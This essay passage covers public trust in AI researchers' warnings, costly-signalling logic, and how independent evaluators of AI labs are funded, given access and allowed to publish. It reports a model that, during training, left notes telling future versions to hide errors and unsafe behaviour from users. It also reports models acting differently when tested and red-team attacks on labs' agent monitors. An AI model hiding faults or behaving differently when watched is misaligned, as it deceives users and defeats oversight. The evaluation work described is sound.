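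September was a bad month for the industry's reputation, and the polls came after the reports on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation. But many people seem to believe the warning while distrusting the companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. These answers are quite consistent, since distrusting the people who build a dangerous machine is another reason to fear it.

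The public has much more confidence in scientists than in AI executives. When Pew Research Center asked 5,111 adults how much confidence they had in scientists "to act in the best interests of the public", 28% said a great deal and 49% a fair amount, with a margin of error of 1.7 points (*Americans’ confidence in scientists*, 2026). The combined 77% was well above the figures for business leaders and elected officials and almost the same as a year earlier, but ten points lower than in April 2020. Most of the fall came during the first two years of the pandemic, mainly among Republicans. Now 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans have at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists.

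Trust in government information depends on who is president. In the AP-NORC (2026) survey, published in September with USAFacts, 44% of adults had at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies. Between 2024 and 2026, the share rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats. CBS News reports that nearly two-thirds of Americans doubt that government policy will ensure AI is used appropriately.

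These pollsters asked different questions, so the difference between 77% and 24% doesn't measure how working for a company affects trust in scientists. Nor do the surveys show whether the public would treat an Anthropic researcher as a scientist or as part of the company. The closest evidence is a February 2026 survey of 1,650 adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center. *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders* (2026) reports that respondents had significantly more confidence in the agencies' career scientists than in their leaders. The public can evidently tell staff from leaders, but it may not make the same distinction for AI researchers who, unlike career scientists at the Centers for Disease Control, own part of their employer.

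### How much a costly warning proves

People often judge a warning by what the speaker gave up to make it. The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic in 1973, using the example of job applicants who signal their ability by getting a degree. A signal is informative only if it is harder to send for people who lack the quality it is meant to show. A researcher's warning is therefore good evidence of sincerity if insincere researchers would rarely give it.

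A warning is more credible when giving it requires a sacrifice, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 researchers sincerely fear AI and another 100 only pretend to. Signing a public letter requires little sacrifice, so 80 of the sincere researchers and 40 of the insincere ones sign. A listener should then be 80/120, or 67%, confident that a signatory is sincere. If giving the warning instead means giving up a fortune, and only 30 sincere researchers and three insincere ones do so, the listener should be 30/33, or 91%, confident.

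In general, if the listener starts with a probability p that the speaker is sincere, and sincere and insincere people give the warning with probabilities s and i, the probability of sincerity after hearing the warning is ps / (ps + (1 − p)i). For a given p, this depends only on the ratio of s to i, which is two for the warning that requires little sacrifice and ten for the one that requires a large sacrifice.

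| Belief in sincerity at the start | After a cheap warning | After a costly warning | If she never gives the costly warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 77% | 19% |
| 50% | 67% | 91% | 42% |

The last column shows that staying in a job is only weak evidence against a researcher's sincerity, although a popular argument holds that AI researchers would resign if they really believed their own warnings. In this example, 70 of the 100 sincere researchers never make the sacrifice, so a listener who was 50% sure of a researcher's sincerity should still be 42% sure when she stays in her job. Researchers stay for the money, but also for the work, their colleagues or the hope of doing some good.

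The real ratio for warnings that require a sacrifice is probably lower than ten, because resigning can bring fame, job offers and invitations to testify, which an insincere person might enjoy. The size of the sacrifice also depends on what the speaker has left. Coxon gave up his first Anthropic shares, whereas a founder who pledges 80% of a $20 billion stake still has $4 billion. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement was closer to a warning that requires little sacrifice, because OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

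All of this concerns whether researchers are sincere, and sincere people can be wrong. The Manhattan Project's scientists feared a German bomb, but Germany was not close to building one. A researcher who gives up $10 million shows that she believes what she says, but giving up the money doesn't strengthen her evidence. A thousand signatures aren't a thousand independent observations, because the signatories read the same papers and talk to one another. Some warnings are hard to check even afterwards. If humanity survives until 2036, that won't show that Hubinger was wrong to put the risk at more than 10%. Somebody has to examine the models to find out whether researchers are right.

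### What outsiders can test

Physicists who lacked the clearance to examine a bomb could sometimes examine its fallout. In March 1954 radioactive ash from an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and Japanese scientists analysed the ash. Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos ten years earlier, used their measurements to work out that most of the bomb's energy came from splitting ordinary uranium. In 1955 he published this finding, which meant the bomb was far dirtier than the American government had admitted. His case was unusual because it depended on an accident that contaminated the boat's crew and on one of the few independent physicists who knew how such weapons worked.

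With a released AI model, anyone with a subscription can do something similar. If a company claims that its model refuses to help with nerve agents, a student can ask it in a hundred different ways and publish the answers. Other people can repeat her test the next day. If the model is free to download, she can also inspect its weights and retrain it. People therefore don't have to rely on an AI researcher's character or finances to judge her claims about a released model, which is her biggest advantage over Bethe or Teller.

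Customers can't test everything. To measure how well a model can attack computers, a tester has to switch off the safeguards that stop it from trying. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, did this with OpenAI models and gave them internet access so that they would work more like real attackers. OpenAI says the models' use of the public internet during these tests led to one of several incidents that the company later disclosed. Such tests are useful, but they shouldn't be open to every student.

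The larger gap concerns unreleased models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version, shortly before release, could not have caught the Hugging Face attack because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company's staff may use a model for months before its release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo tests AI for deception and offers monitoring software, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the events at Hugging Face support it.

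OpenAI has published another example. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. A customer who tested only the finished model could not have seen those notes.

### Who pays the evaluators

Outsiders who examine unreleased models include government institutes, nonprofits and businesses, which are funded differently. Taxpayers fund the British and American institutes, so neither needs a company's fees. But governments also want their countries to lead in AI, and a federal inspector's verdict would probably convince mainly the president's supporters.

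METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, depends largely on donors, and raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. In its early days, AI companies gave it free computing for research, as *Clarifying METR's auditing role* acknowledges, and it worked with them only through informal pilots. Its donor funding lets it risk annoying a company, but it can't do its job if the company then denies it access.

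Accenture, a consulting firm, is in a weaker position. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the companies they assess. Accenture may well meet that condition, and it is too big to need Anthropic's fee, but it wants to keep selling services built on Claude.

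A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The Enron scandal exposed this conflict of interest in accounting. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for consulting and other work there, and it approved accounts that turned out to be fraudulent. Congress then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, but no comparable rule applies to AI evaluators.

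Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is one of four organisations that OpenAI chose for its own programme in November. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because the main audience for its findings will be OpenAI's own researchers. He also relays a report that Goodfire turned down an OpenAI offer of more than $5 billion. That suggests it values its independence, and few evaluators get the chance to send such a costly signal.

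### What evaluators can see

Outside testers used to see little more than the model itself. OpenAI said in response to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that it had given early versions and release candidates of its o3 model to assessors, including METR, Apollo and the two governments' institutes.

Anthropic now gives METR much more access. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to colleagues.

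Altman promised "employee-like access" too, but OpenAI's programme offers less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. They can see some unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, but each has a limited task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months checking whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

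The main complaint is that Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them with something substantial, they have to tell OpenAI first. An employee who knows something damaging about a model is unlikely to share it on those terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages either, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

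Even limited access can reveal real problems. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI and found more. The companies' own security teams had presumably missed these weaknesses.

Access also makes evaluators a target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they got nothing sensitive. But an organisation that knows the secrets of two rival companies needs better security than most charities have.

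### What evaluators may publish

An evaluator who can't publish may improve a company's safety but can do little for its credibility. The American government's confidential tests are the clearest case. The Center for Democracy and Technology has asked the White House to publish at least the framework for them. Britain's institute publishes some of its findings, including its own account of the incident with OpenAI's models.

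Anthropic's publication terms vary by evaluator. SecureBio, a nonprofit that does narrower tests on biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish, but Anthropic has waived its right to block METR's reports. It can ask METR for cuts only in defined categories, such as customer data, legal advice and details of a model's design. METR can describe the cuts in general terms and say whether it thinks they were justified.

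OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unflattering. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it falls well short of what Altman promised.

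The right to report what is missing is valuable because it lets outsiders know what to ask about. If Apollo writes that OpenAI declined to confirm an important statement, a journalist or a senator can follow up. In 1963, by contrast, Teller and Bradbury could not publicly describe much of the evidence they disagreed about.

But a reader still can't check the evidence that a company removes, such as the material Anthropic cut from METR's study of its pace. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its report. METR tries to mark each conclusion that depends on material the public can't see.

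The reader has to trust METR for those conclusions, much as the senators had to trust a physicist. But METR also publishes its measurements of released models, which outsiders such as Witkin and Naam have criticized in detail. A reader who thinks those measurements survived the criticism has some reason to believe METR about a model she can't test herself.
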